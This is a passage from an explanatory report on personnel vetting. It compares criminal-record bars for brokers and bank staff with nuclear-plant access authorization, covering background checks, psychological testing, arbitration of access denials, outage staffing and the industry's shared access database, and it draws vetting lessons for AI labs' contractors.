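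The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* limits this discretion. A licensee may not deny access solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old whose outcome the FBI's record doesn't show. It also may not use the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age, or in a way that infringes First Amendment rights. A reviewing official could find it hard to decide how to weigh a trespassing arrest at an antinuclear protest.

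The word "solely" means that the official can't deny access just because of an old theft arrest with no known outcome, but can still consider that arrest alongside two similar arrests or a dismissal for stealing.

Before a final denial, the licensee must show the applicant the FBI's record and allow at least ten days to begin a challenge. If the applicant disputes an entry, the FBI asks the agency that supplied it to verify or correct it, and the licensee cannot deny access based on the record until the FBI responds.

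Applicants have to disclose their history, and falsifying it is sufficient cause for denial. An official can weigh an old conviction that an applicant admits to, but hiding it can matter more than the conviction itself because it gives the official a current reason for distrust.

### One theft conviction under three sets of rules

Suppose a 35-year-old applicant stole $6,000 worth of tools from a warehouse when she was 26. A state court convicted her of felony theft nine years ago and sentenced her to probation, and she has had no trouble with the law since.

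A broker-dealer can't hire her without FINRA's approval, because the felony is less than ten years old. The bar will end in a year, so few firms would sponsor her now. A bank may turn her down, but it can hire her today without asking the FDIC, because more than seven years have passed since the theft. Before the 2022 act, it would probably have needed the FDIC's consent.

At a nuclear plant, the reviewing official would want to know whether she disclosed the conviction, whether she completed her probation and what her later employers think of her. The official might also ask what the job involves, since an old theft of tools may matter more if she would be running the tool store than if she would be inspecting welds. The rule doesn't say how much weight to give this, and two plants could reasonably reach different decisions.

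Different facts can reverse the two financial results. The table assumes that no regulator has issued a separate order against the person and that the bank embezzler was convicted under the federal law on theft by bank staff.

| Record | Broker-dealer | Bank | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony theft, convicted nine years ago | Barred for one more year | Not barred | Official decides |
| Misdemeanor theft of a roommate's cash, two years ago | Barred for eight more years | Not barred | Official decides |
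| Felony drunk driving, two years ago | Barred for eight more years | Not barred | Official decides |
| Embezzlement from a bank, convicted eleven years ago | Not barred | Barred unless the FDIC consents | Official decides |
| Arrest for theft nine years ago, outcome unknown | Not barred unless a conviction turns up | Not barred unless a recent enough offense turns up | Official can't deny access for this alone |

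Someone who stole a roommate's cash two years ago can work as a bank teller but can't work for a broker-dealer, even in the back office. The two jobs don't seem to differ enough in risk to explain this. The rules differ mostly because Congress rewrote the law for banks in 2022 and left the one for broker-dealers alone.

### Fixed bars or judgment

A fixed bar treats people with the same record alike, and they can find out where they stand before they apply. The SEC counts this as a benefit, since one stated purpose of its fingerprint rule is to deter people with serious criminal records from seeking jobs in the industry. But the consistency holds only within one set of rules. Theft stops disqualifying someone from working at a bank after seven years, but from working at a brokerage only after ten. Congress set the two periods separately, and nothing known about thieves explains the difference.

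Fixed bars are also quick to apply when the record is complete. The FBI responds in about two days, and comparing a conviction with a list takes minutes. Fixed bars lose this advantage when the record shows an arrest but no disposition, because someone has to find out whether the person was convicted. A reviewing official at a nuclear plant has the same problem but can weigh the rest of the file in the meantime.

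The best argument for a fixed bar is that it resists pressure. A manager who has been short of staff for months will be tempted to decide that an applicant's felony was a youthful mistake. The NRC gave in to similar pressure when hiring its own staff in the 1980s. A brokerage firm can't lawfully make that exception for a disqualified person, however short of staff it is. Firms can still fail to apply the bar, as J.P. Morgan and Citigroup did for years, but FINRA was able to show that they had broken a clear rule, which is much easier than showing that a reviewing official had been too forgiving.

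The main argument for using judgment is that a conviction may have nothing to do with the job. Securities law makes every felony disqualifying for ten years, although a drunk driver isn't obviously more likely to steal from customers. The bar harms the person, who may have changed, and the employer, who loses a good worker. When Congress shortened the banking bars, it accepted that Section 19 had been keeping out people who posed little risk.

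There is little evidence that the bars prevent much harm. FINRA didn't accuse any of the few disqualified people at J.P. Morgan and Citigroup of stealing. But the bars may have discouraged many others from applying, and the firms had checked some of their staff against other lists, so nobody can tell from these cases how many thefts the bars prevent.

A fixed bar can also make an employer careless about everyone it doesn't cover. A person who has been fired three times for copying confidential files may never have been arrested, and a firm that only checks convictions against a list will let them through. The nuclear official has to consider the rest of the file and can deny access based on it. But using judgment costs more, because the employer needs a trained official, a proper investigation and an appeal process.

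An employer could combine the two approaches, using a fixed bar for a short list of recent crimes closely related to the job and having an official judge everything else. Deciding who should be able to make exceptions is harder. In finance, a firm that wants to hire a barred person has to convince FINRA or the FDIC, neither of which needs the job filled. A nuclear plant's internal review covers only people who appeal against losing or being refused access. If the reviewing official lets in someone with a serious record, nobody outside the company has to agree first, although auditors and NRC inspectors may read the file later. An employer that copies the nuclear approach could require a second approval, from someone outside the hiring manager's chain of command, whenever an official clears a person with a serious conviction.

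## The nuclear background investigation and psychological test

A nuclear plant's reviewing official weighs a file that includes the applicant's criminal record. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the applicant's signed consent, a personal history, proof of identity, checks on past jobs, credit and references, and a psychological test.

Suppose a 30-year-old instrument technician applies for unescorted access for the first time on July 1, 2026. He grew up in Spain, moved to the United States two years ago and has had several jobs since.

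### Consent, personal history and identity

The licensee can't start any part of the investigation until the technician signs a consent form, which also lets the licensee share his information with other plants. He may withdraw his consent at any time, which ends his application. But the licensee still finishes any checks already under way, records his reason for withdrawing and makes the record available to other licensees. If an applicant withdraws just before an investigator calls a former boss, the next plant he applies to can see that record.

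The applicant then writes out his personal history. The rule mostly lets the licensee decide what to ask, but the applicant must report any earlier denial of access. Investigators can compare the history with employers' accounts and with records, which is a good way to expose lies, but only about the things they check.

The licensee confirms his identity by checking that his Social Security number belongs to him and, because he is a foreign national, that his immigration status is what he claims. It also compares his fingerprint results with the name he gave. This comparison can expose an impostor only if the FBI already has that person's prints under another name.

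The NRC's June 2026 proposal would remove these identity steps from the rule and keep some of them in guidance. The agency argues that plants would still tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the government's terrorist watchlist, who has access. This is a weak substitute because a watchlist search on a false name may find nothing.

### Three years of jobs

The employment check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. Investigators must question every employer from the most recent year, however brief the job. For the two years before that, they need to question only one employer for each calendar month, the one the applicant claims to have worked for longest that month. They must also find out what the applicant did while unemployed.

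| The technician's jobs | Must the licensee question the employer? |
|---|---|
| Instrument contractor, January 2026 to now | Yes |
| Chemical plant, two weeks in September 2025 | Yes, because it was in the last year |
| Refinery, August 2024 to August 2025 | Yes |
| Laboratory, one week in May 2025, alongside the refinery job | No, because he worked longer for the refinery that month |
| Power station in Spain, 2021 to June 2024 | Yes |
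| Factory in Spain, 2018 to 2021 | No, because it ended more than three years ago |

If the laboratory fired him for copying confidential files, the licensee may never find out. Leaving the job off a form that asks for it would be grounds for denial, but the rule doesn't require anyone to call the laboratory. The rule sets minimums, and a licensee can look further.

Applicants give their reason for leaving each job and say whether the employer would rehire them. Veterans report their type of discharge and any disciplinary action that bears on trustworthiness. If an applicant claims to have been studying, the licensee verifies that they enrolled and received grades that suggest they took part.

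If the chemical plant refuses to answer, or provides nothing within three business days, the licensee records this and finds a source it hasn't already used, such as a former coworker. That source only has to confirm that the technician worked there, so the licensee can satisfy the rule without learning why he left, which is usually the most useful thing a former employer knows. The rule asks for a "best effort", and a determined investigator will learn more than one working through a checklist.

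### Credit and references

The credit check covers everything a national credit agency holds on the applicant. When the NRC wrote the 2009 rule, some commenters wanted it to limit how far back the check could go, but it refused because it wanted plants to see all available financial information. Investigators also look for signs that someone has misused a Social Security number.

A credit report can reveal heavy debts, which might make a bribe tempting. It won't show money owed to a relative or a bookmaker, and it often doesn't show why someone fell behind, since medical bills and gambling can produce similar reports. Most people in debt don't steal or sabotage anything, so a bad report is a better reason to ask questions than to deny access.

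The technician has only two years of credit history in the United States. If a foreign national, or an American who has lived abroad, has less than seven years of U.S. credit history, the licensee must seek information from a relevant source in the other country and document every attempt. The NRC recognized in 2009 that some countries have no credit agencies like the American ones, so it let plants use other sources, which might include a letter from the technician's Spanish bank.

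The licensee has to try to get an applicant's financial records, but it can admit someone from a country that provides none, even though it has learned much less about them than about an applicant from the United States. An AI lab that recruits internationally would face the same problem with many of its applicants, and the law also limits its use of credit reports.

References can't be close relatives or members of the applicant's household, and the investigator must ask them about the applicant's trustworthiness and reliability. The rule doesn't specify how many references to contact or who should choose them. An applicant who chooses his own references will probably pick people who like him. An investigator can partly reduce this bias by asking each reference to name someone else who knows the applicant.

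The FBI record completes the background investigation. The licensee now knows a fair amount about the technician's past three years, but little about what he did before then unless it led to an arrest or a debt.

### The psychological test

A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist with suitable training conducts the psychological assessment. It must include a standardized, professionally accepted test for personality disturbances or mental illness that could make someone less trustworthy or reliable.

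The test produces scores on several scales, and the psychologist sets a threshold for each one in advance. A score above its threshold leads to an interview, not an automatic denial. Certain powerful jobs require an interview whatever the scores, but an instrument technician generally isn't in one of them, so he will meet a psychologist only if a score is above its threshold.

During the 2009 rulemaking, commenters asked the NRC to let psychologists skip the test and go straight to an interview. The agency refused because it wanted the same thresholds to apply to everyone. It did change how plants handle medical findings. If the psychologist finds a medical condition that could affect the applicant's work, medical staff now look into it first. The reviewing official then receives the results with a recommendation. An earlier draft would have involved the official sooner.

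It is less clear whether the test works. One commenter questioned whether psychological tests had been shown to help judge trustworthiness. The NRC replied that there was considerable research on the subject and that intelligence agencies had long used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2 (MMPI-2), a questionnaire about a person's moods, beliefs and behavior. The NRC gave no sample sizes, effect sizes or error rates in its reply. The agencies evidently trust the test, but their long use of it doesn't show that it predicts misconduct.

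In the same set of comments, the commenter objected on ethical grounds that the rule could force psychologists to violate their professional code, which calls for using interviews in ways that research supports. The NRC answered that, under the code, psychologists should follow the law when the two conflict. That answer may settle what a psychologist has to do, but it doesn't help a plant decide how much to rely on the result.

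Serious misconduct is also difficult to study. Sabotage at nuclear plants is too rare for researchers to compare saboteurs' scores with other workers' scores, so they have to study more common problems, such as theft or drug use at work. A test that predicts petty theft reasonably well may be little help in predicting sabotage. Researchers also usually can't find out what rejected applicants would have done.

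Researchers often express a test's accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means that scores are unrelated to later behavior and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply, 50 of them would go on to commit serious misconduct, and the correlation between scores and misconduct is 0.3. If the plant interviews the 100 people with the most worrying scores, about 12 of them will be among the 50 (assuming that scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow a bell curve). That is more than double the five or so it would find by picking 100 people at random. But the plant would still miss about 38 of the 50, and about 88 of the 100 people it interviewed would not have committed serious misconduct.

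This supports using the test to choose whom to interview, as the rule does, but not rejecting people because of their scores. It also supports interviewing everyone in the most powerful jobs, since most people who would misbehave don't stand out on the test.

The MMPI-2 includes scales meant to detect implausibly favorable answers. Honest applicants also try to make a good impression because they want the job, so a high score on these scales doesn't prove that someone is hiding something. A psychologist can follow up on a high score in an interview. But someone who fakes well enough to stay below every threshold won't be interviewed by a psychologist unless they are applying for one of the most powerful jobs.

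The June 2026 proposal would let more plants drop the assessment by opening the lighter vetting program to qualifying plants under any licensing framework. The NRC is proposing this because those plants pose less risk, not because it doubts the assessment.

### How the official decides

The rule gives the reviewing official no points system for weighing the file, and the NRC declined in 2009 to add automatic disqualifiers. The official might be satisfied with the technician if his main employers speak well of him, his bank confirms that he paid his debts and the psychologist has no concerns. The official might hesitate if the refinery described repeated arguments over safety procedures and one of the technician's references mentioned his temper, because two unconnected people describing the same problem would mean more than either account alone.

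A complete file can still contain gaps. If an employer doesn't respond or a foreign bank won't help, the required information may be little more than a record that the licensee tried to get it. The official needs to distinguish these cases from checks that obtained information and found nothing wrong.

A licensee can use the information in a decision for only 30 days. If the technician's credit report arrives on July 6 and the letter from Spain on August 12, the licensee would probably have to order a new credit report. The limit keeps officials from relying on stale information, but it also pressures investigators to stop waiting for a slow source.

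### Review after a denial

If the official turns the technician down, the licensee must give him its reasons. On written request, it must also promptly give him or his representative all the information related to the denial, though it may remove the names of sources and other private details. Hiding names makes former colleagues more willing to speak frankly, but it also makes a false accusation harder to rebut, because the technician may not be able to show that his accuser had a grudge.

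The managers who conduct the internal review must be impartial, but they still work for the company that rejected the worker, and they may be reluctant to overrule a colleague on a question of security. In April 2005, a reviewer at Exelon, a large nuclear operator, upheld the company's rejection of a worker. According to court records published by Justia, his union sought arbitration, and Exelon sued in December 2006, before the hearing.

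### Can an arbitrator overturn a denial?

An arbitrator is a private person whom an employer and a union choose to settle a dispute. From 1991 to 2009, the NRC accepted that arbitrators could review access denials at unionized plants. The 2009 rule required an internal review but did not make clear whether arbitration was still allowed.

Unions thought workers had a lot to lose if they were denied access. *Unescorted access changes threaten to leave nuclear workers at risk*, published by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), quotes a union official who called the loss of access "essentially a career-ender". The Electrical Worker's *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012) describes members who had won their jobs back in arbitration but still couldn't return to work because the plant refused them access.

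The case that tested the new rule began when Exelon fired two workers. One had failed a drug and alcohol test and lied about his substance abuse, and the other had lied about his alcohol abuse. Exelon withdrew their access because the lies made them untrustworthy. When the workers sought arbitration, Exelon asked a district court to declare that arbitrators couldn't restore access, and the court agreed.

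The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on March 29, 2012. According to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012), the court reasoned that the NRC had not abandoned "an important, longstanding, and controversial policy" without clearly announcing it. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator may review denial of unescorted access to Nuclear Facilities* (2012) adds that the court relied on the NRC's long record of approving arbitrators' reviews of access denials. The court held only that the NRC's rule didn't forbid arbitration, and the workers' right to it came from their union contract.

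In May, the court refused Exelon's request to reconsider. Posner (2012), a judge of the same court, wrote separately in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers* that the ruling was legally correct but the result disturbing. He argued that arbitrators tend to compromise because they depend on both sides for future work. In labor cases, they commonly reinstate the worker without back pay and with a warning that this is the last chance. That may be sensible after an ordinary dismissal, but a plant can't give reactor access to someone it only partly trusts.

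Posner acknowledged some evidence against this theory. Arbitrators also want a reputation for competence, and a study of disputes between investors and governments found no tendency to split the difference. He doubted that this applied to labor cases. He wanted the NRC or Congress to create a government review of arbitrators' decisions, where workers could also challenge wrongful denials. Another option was to let an arbitrator restore access only if the worker was right in every respect.

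A worker mistakenly denied access may also be able to sue in state or federal court. The NRC took that position in 1991, and an amendment to the Seventh Circuit's *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012) cited it, though Posner wrote that nuclear companies claimed the right to withdraw access without review by any judge.

### What happened after the ruling

Exelon agreed to arbitrate three cases, and the NRC was asked whether the company's criteria for denying access were protected safeguards information. If they were, the plant might have to defend a decision in arbitration without freely disclosing the criteria it had used.

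The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the NRC in January 2013 to amend its regulations to limit outside review, but later withdrew the petition. NRC staff then pursued the change themselves. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) reported that the staff considered the Seventh Circuit's decision contrary to the agency's rules and had recommended new rules in late 2015. The commissioners told the staff to proceed and to include a robust appeal process for workers.

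Courts continued to send disputes to arbitrators. Kennelly (2015), in *Exelon Generation Company LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, ordered Exelon to arbitrate another group of grievances. BNSK Law's *Revocation of required security clearance does not change nature of discharge dispute* describes a case in which NextEra, the owner of the Point Beach plant, withdrew a worker's access and fired him after he reported a drunk-driving charge. NextEra argued that the arbitration agreement did not cover access, and the Seventh Circuit disagreed.

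The NRC eventually looked for evidence that arbitration had made plants less safe. Its *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) gives figures from the electrical workers' union. Over 32 years, 371 people lost their access and their jobs. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 returned to work. The NRC found that none of the 14 had harmed safety or security. Exelon also reported four cases in which arbitrators had reversed its decisions, and the NRC knew of no resulting safety or security problems.

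Reinstatement was rare, at about 4 percent of those who lost access, but these figures are weak evidence that it was safe. Even if one in twenty reinstated workers went on to cause harm, there would be about an even chance of seeing none among 14. The union's data were also incomplete, since they came only from its own local branches.

The NRC's staff concluded that the risk was too small to justify a new rule, whose net cost they estimated at $4.5 million. The commissioners voted 3–1 on August 7, 2019, to drop the rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019). Arbitration therefore remained possible, but a plant that follows an arbitrator's order can still violate NRC rules. In one of the four Exelon cases, the arbitrator ordered the company to delete disqualifying information from the industry's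 shared database. Exelon complied, and the NRC recorded a violation because its rules require plants to keep such information there, though it imposed no penalty.

Arbitration also helps only workers whose union contract provides for it. Posner noted that employers at nonunion plants can withdraw access as they please, subject only to the internal review. Staff at a nonunion AI lab would be in a similar position. The lab could give them a fairer hearing by having someone outside the company review denials, but that reviewer would need to understand security and not depend on pleasing either side for future work.

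## Clearing temporary workers for refueling outages

During a refueling outage, a plant shuts down a reactor, replaces part of its fuel, and does the inspections and repairs that crews can't do while the reactor is running. The regular staff is too small for this work, so the plant brings in welders, pipefitters, electricians and other temporary workers, often several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand. They all need access at about the same time, and most leave within weeks.

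### The spring and fall rush

Reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). Refueling can take as few as 10 days, but outages usually last longer. EIA's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024) reports that refueling outages averaged 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, down from 38 days in 2023. The longest, at Sequoyah Unit 2 in Tennessee, lasted 59 days.

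Plants mostly refuel in spring and fall, when demand for electricity is lowest, so they need temporary workers at the same times. POWER's *Planning Is Key to Successful Nuclear Refueling Outages* reports that from 2018 through 2023, between 15 and about 23 gigawatts of nuclear capacity was out of service when outages peaked in mid-April, and about as much in late October. A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. The trade website NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap* counted 22 refueling outages scheduled for that fall and 34 for spring 2026. If each brought in 1,000 people, plants would have to clear 56,000 arrivals across the two seasons, many of them the same people moving from plant to plant.

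Each extra day of an outage costs a 1,000-megawatt plant $960,000 in lost electricity sales, based on output of 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. The plant also has to keep paying the crews.

The start date can also move. NukeWorker found that only 12 of the 22 outages in fall 2025 began within three days of the utility's published date. Six began later and four began earlier. An early start leaves less time to finish vetting.

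Skilled workers are scarce too. nuclear-news' *Is a nuclear maintenance crisis looming?* (2026) reports on a survey of engineers, operators and maintenance teams in the United States and Canada. More than two-thirds named a lack of qualified contractors as one of the two most likely causes of a longer outage or a late restart. This is a single trade survey, but managers at a plant short of welders clearly have a reason to hope that a welder's background check finds no problems.

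### What a returning worker can skip

A plant must end a worker's access once they have spent more than 30 days in a row outside a qualifying access program, so many temporary workers lose access between jobs. If they left in good standing, the next plant can skip some of the checks under the Code of Federal Regulations, depending on how long they have been away. The time away runs from the day after their access ended to the day they apply again.

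| Gap | What the plant must check | When the employment check must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Consent, personal history and identity | Not required |
| 31 to 365 days | The background investigation, with a lighter employment check | Within five business days after access resumes, or ten in some cases |
| 366 days to under three years | The background investigation, with an employment check covering the time since the worker last had access, and a new psychological test | Before access |
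| Three years or more | Everything, as for a new applicant | Before access |

The rule is not entirely clear about workers who have been away for 31 to 365 days. Read literally, it still requires new credit, reference and criminal record checks before they enter, and lets the plant postpone only the employment check. For each month that check covers, the plant needs to question only the employer the worker claims to have worked for longest that month.

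If that check isn't finished after five business days, the plant can take another five only if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. After that, it must withdraw the worker's access until it finishes the check.

These cutoffs favor workers who travel between plants. A boilermaker who works only on one reactor's outages comes back after 17 months or more and has to repeat the psychological test each time. One who works at a different plant every spring and fall has gaps of about five months between jobs, and could work an entire career without retaking the test unless they move into one of the critical jobs that require a new assessment every five years.

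A plant can also rely on vetting that other plants have already done, and it can see a worker's status in the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), the industry's shared record. It must make sure that the other program kept those checks up to the NRC's standard, and its own reviewing official still makes the decision. This saves much repeated work, but a mistake in one plant's vetting can carry over to the next plant where the worker is employed.

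The NRC's June 2026 proposal would keep the same cutoffs but swap the names of the two middle categories. "Update" would mean a gap of more than a year, and "reinstatement" would mean a shorter one. Plants would need to revise their procedures carefully, because a screener who follows the old labels could skip a psychological test.

Two other parts of the proposal could weaken the checks on returning workers. The rule would no longer spell out how to verify identity, one of only three steps for someone who has been away for 30 days or less. Plants could also discard certain vetting records after three years instead of five. The test for allowing the extra five days covers the past five years, so a plant applying it might have no record of a problem from four years ago.

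### Time and cost per worker

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements*, prepared for the 2009 rule, assumes that a background check takes six hours of a manager's time at $150 an hour, or $900. The psychological test costs about $73 to buy. The worker spends two hours on it, at $100 an hour, and the psychologist spends about one hour, at $150. The total for a first-time worker is about $1,320. Someone in a critical job also needs an interview, which adds about $200.

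These rough figures are in 2009 prices and leave out fingerprinting fees, drug and alcohol tests, training, and wages for workers waiting for clearance. The $900 estimate was for people who could affect a plant through its computers, and a welder who has had six employers in a year may take longer to check.

The NRC estimated only the costs that the 2009 rule added to existing requirements, and it didn't separate first-time workers from returning ones. A returning worker should cost less to clear because the plant has less vetting to do, but the savings depend on how long ago the worker last had access and how quickly former employers respond.

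The NRC estimated that each site would also spend 660 hours a year on vetting records, at a cost of $56,000. In June 2026, it proposed changes to its physical protection rules that it estimated would save 56 licensees and applicants about 25,600 hours of paperwork a year, or roughly 460 hours each. Vetting accounts for only part of that saving.

Plants and their contractors can pay a screening company to do much of the investigation. Day & Zimmermann, which offers this service, claims in its marketing that it carries out more than 10,000 investigations a year, works with 10 nuclear utilities and more than 250 industry vendors, and has gone 14 years without a finding in audits by the Nuclear Energy Institute. Even if these claims are accurate, a clean audit mainly shows that the screeners followed the required steps, and it can't show how many dishonest applicants they missed.

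Under the current rule, a plant must audit off-site screening contractors about every 12 months. The NRC has proposed extending this to 24 months. A contractor could then work through about four outage seasons between audits, so a bad habit could affect thousands of files before anyone noticed.

### Clearing a thousand arrivals

Suppose a plant needs 1,000 temporary workers on the first day of an outage. The table uses the NRC's figure of six hours for a first-time worker. The other times and the mix of gaps are assumptions.

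| Gap | Workers | Hours per worker | Total hours | Hours needed before access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 31 to 365 days | 550 | 2 | 1,100 | 550 |
| 366 days to under three years | 150 | 4 | 600 | 600 |
| New, or three years or more | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,950 | 2,400 |

The plant has 20 screeners, who each spend six hours a day on files, for a total of 120 hours a day. They start 20 business days before the outage with the work that must be finished before anyone enters, which takes all 20 days.

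The 350 workers who are new or have been away for more than a year make up about a third of the arrivals but take three-quarters of the screeners' time before the outage. If they apply late, they are also the most likely to miss the first day, because the plant has to wait to hear from their former employers and the psychologist.

Once the outage begins, the screeners have a second queue. They still have to check the recent jobs of the 550 workers who are now inside after 31 to 365 days away. At one hour per worker, this takes 4.6 business days, just within the limit of five. But the plant must give a former employer three business days to answer before it turns to another source. If a screener first contacts an employer on the third day, those three days end on the sixth, after the deadline.

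At 120 checks a day, the screeners would contact the employers of 310 workers on the third day or later. If one in ten of those employers didn't reply, 31 workers would need the extension. An auditor could reasonably object that a delay caused by having too few screeners is within the plant's control. The plant could avoid most of the problem by writing to all the employers as soon as the workers apply, because waiting for a reply takes none of the screeners' time.

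If all 1,000 workers were new, the investigations would take 6,000 hours, or ten weeks for the same team. Starting ten weeks early would create other problems, because the information in a file can be used for a decision for only 30 days, and a worker cleared in the first few weeks could lose access by spending more than 30 days outside an access program before the outage.

The plant could hire 50 screeners instead of 20, but it would need them for only a few weeks, in the same seasons when other plants need screeners.

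At the NRC's prices, the investigations and psychological tests would cost about $1.32 million for 1,000 new workers and $590,000 for the assumed mix. The saving of roughly $730,000 is less than the value of one lost day of electricity, so the shortcuts for returning workers help the plant more by saving time than by saving money.

### How haste leads to errors

The shortcuts make it easier for a returning worker to hide a recent problem. Suppose a pipefitter leaves a plant in good standing in April. In July, a refinery hires him and fires him a week later for theft, and he spends the rest of the month working for a friend. He applies to work another outage in September. Even if he lists both jobs, the screener needs to call only the friend, because that job lasted longer. If he were applying for the first time, the screener would have to call the refinery too.

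With the extension, he could also work inside the plant for ten business days before it hears from a former employer. That is two weeks, or about 40 percent of an average 34-day outage. If his job takes only a week, he could finish and leave before that happens.

Before the September 2001 attacks, plants had more freedom to grant workers temporary access while parts of their background investigations were unfinished. After the orders of 2002 and 2003, these investigations became "expanded, expedited, and more thorough", as the NRC put it in the 2009 rule.

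It is hard to make an investigation both faster and more thorough. For new workers, the current rule puts thoroughness first, because the reviewing official can't let them in until all the required information has arrived. For workers who have been away for 31 to 365 days, it still allows a short period of access before the employment check is complete. The case for this exception is that another plant has already investigated these workers fully and they have only a few months to account for.

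That argument is reasonable for most workers but weakest for the recruited insider. Someone who wants help inside a plant would do well to approach a worker who has a clean record and regularly returns. A few months between jobs is long enough to recruit that worker, and a call to their last employer probably wouldn't reveal it.

Haste can also affect the people doing the checks. When a former employer doesn't respond, the rule allows a screener to accept a coworker's word that the applicant worked there. With an outage days away, the screener has little reason to keep trying to learn why the applicant left. A reviewing official with 200 files to read would also find it hard to send one back.

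Foreign specialists raise a similar problem. An equipment maker may send an engineer from abroad for a week, and the plant must first confirm the engineer's immigration status. A federal database may show that a visitor isn't eligible for employment in the United States, even though the visitor may lawfully do business there. NRC guidance announced in February 2026 therefore lets plants confirm status in other ways, by "evaluating an accumulation of information", including when circumstances are urgent. This flexibility is sensible, but a manager whose repair is holding up a restart might be tempted to apply it too loosely.

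A safer way to handle an urgent case is to bring the person in as an escorted visitor, which the NRC's 2026 proposal names as an option in "exigent circumstances". This works for a few specialists but not for a whole crew. If one escort could watch five people, a plant would need 40 escorts on every shift for 200 uncleared workers, and it would have to pull those escorts from other jobs.

### What an AI lab could reuse

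AI labs use contractors too, such as data center technicians, outside security testers and consultants. Some of the practices that make outage vetting fast would help a lab straight away. It could send inquiries to every former employer on the day a contractor applies, and have its screeners start with the slowest files. It could also keep the files of contractors who leave in good standing and, when they return, check only the time since they left.

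But nuclear plants save most of this time because the same workers keep returning. In the example of 1,000 arrivals, the shortcuts cut the screeners' work by about half. Suppose a lab brings in 100 contractors, of whom 20 have worked there in the past year and 80 are new. With the same times per person, screening them would take 520 hours instead of 600, a saving of only 13 percent.

A lab would also find it hard to rely on another lab's vetting. A nuclear plant can trust another plant's file because both follow the same rule and answer to the same regulator. Labs have no common standard, so one lab wouldn't know whether another had called every recent employer or only searched for a criminal record. A group of labs could agree on a standard and have an outside auditor check that they follow it, but they would benefit only if enough contractors moved between them.

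A lab should not adopt nuclear plants' practice of granting access before the employment check is complete, at least for anyone who can reach model weights. A plant's other defenses make a few days' risk easier to tolerate. A contractor who can copy the weights might need only a few hours to do it, and withdrawing access on the fifth day wouldn't recover them.

Until the check is finished, the contractor could work on systems that hold no weights or research secrets. If the job can't wait, an employee could watch the contractor's screen and approve each command before it runs. That employee would need to know the system well enough to recognize a command that copies files or creates a new account.

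## Reporting dismissals and sharing records between employers

A former employer often knows exactly why a worker left but has little to gain by telling the next employer, and could be sued for a frank answer. Regulators have responded by making employers report. US nuclear plants share their decisions about access, US securities firms file a notice whenever a registered broker leaves, and British financial firms must give one another detailed references.

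### What the nuclear industry's database holds

The Nuclear Energy Institute runs PADS, the industry's shared record of workers' access. By 2010 a contractor had handled its daily administration for more than 20 years, and all 104 US plants used the system, according to Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010).

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the manual that participating plants agree to follow, lists the information they enter in a shared record. For a worker with access, the record gives identifying details, the employer, the dates of the psychological assessment, criminal record check and latest drug test, and the name of the company that holds the supporting file. Another plant can therefore see when a psychologist assessed a welder, but not what the psychologist wrote.

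The entry for a denial is even shorter. It gives the date, shows whether the worker lost access they already had, and names the company that holds the file. It usually gives no reason, except when a drug or alcohol violation triggers a five-year or permanent ban under NRC rules. The next plant has to ask the first plant for the reason for any other denial. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the first plant to answer if the worker has signed a release, and refusing to sign one is grounds for denying access.

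Keeping the reasons out of the database protects workers' privacy, but a denial can stay on record after the file explaining it is gone. Under the manual, plants are supposed to make sure that others can identify anyone denied access since January 1, 1997. But the plant that denied access only has to keep its file for five years, or until any legal proceedings end if that is later. A worker could still have a denial on record from 2015 that nobody can explain. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would shorten the five years to three, so this could happen sooner.

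If an applicant withdraws consent to the investigation, PADS shows the date and the company that holds the request. If the job is canceled instead, the manual doesn't require the plant to share anything, provided the plant hasn't completed any check or found anything worrying. But if a check has already turned up something potentially disqualifying, the plant must evaluate it and share the result, even though the applicant no longer needs access.

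PADS records decisions about access, not dismissals, so a plant can fire a slow worker and still end their access on good terms. When a worker with access is fired for cause, or resigns to avoid it, the reviewing official has to look at the facts and decide whether the person is still trustworthy.

### How one denial closes every plant

Paragraph (o)(6) of the access rule requires plants to correct shared information when it changes. If a plant learns something that casts doubt on a worker's trustworthiness, such as a hidden conviction, it must tell, within the same day, the reviewing official at every other plant where that person has access. If the database is down, it must do this by telephone. Each official then decides what to do at their own plant.

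A person denied access at one plant can't enter any other, even as an escorted visitor, until they pass a new full review or the first plant reverses its decision. To enforce this, plants following the Nuclear Energy Institute's manual check visitors against the database before their first entry each day, except for emergency crews and NRC employees.

The bar treats a denied worker more harshly than a stranger, who can visit with an escort. This makes some sense, because a denial is evidence of a problem and nobody knows anything against the stranger. But plants don't all apply the same standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization* tells workers that a plant may be stricter than the regulations require. A worker whom most plants would accept can therefore lose access to all of them by applying to the strictest one first.

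The rule is more lenient on workers when the delay is the plant's fault. If a plant suspends a worker's access because it hasn't finished a check on time, it records the suspension for other plants but may not call it a denial. Once the worker passes the check, the plant must remove anything that links them to the suspension.

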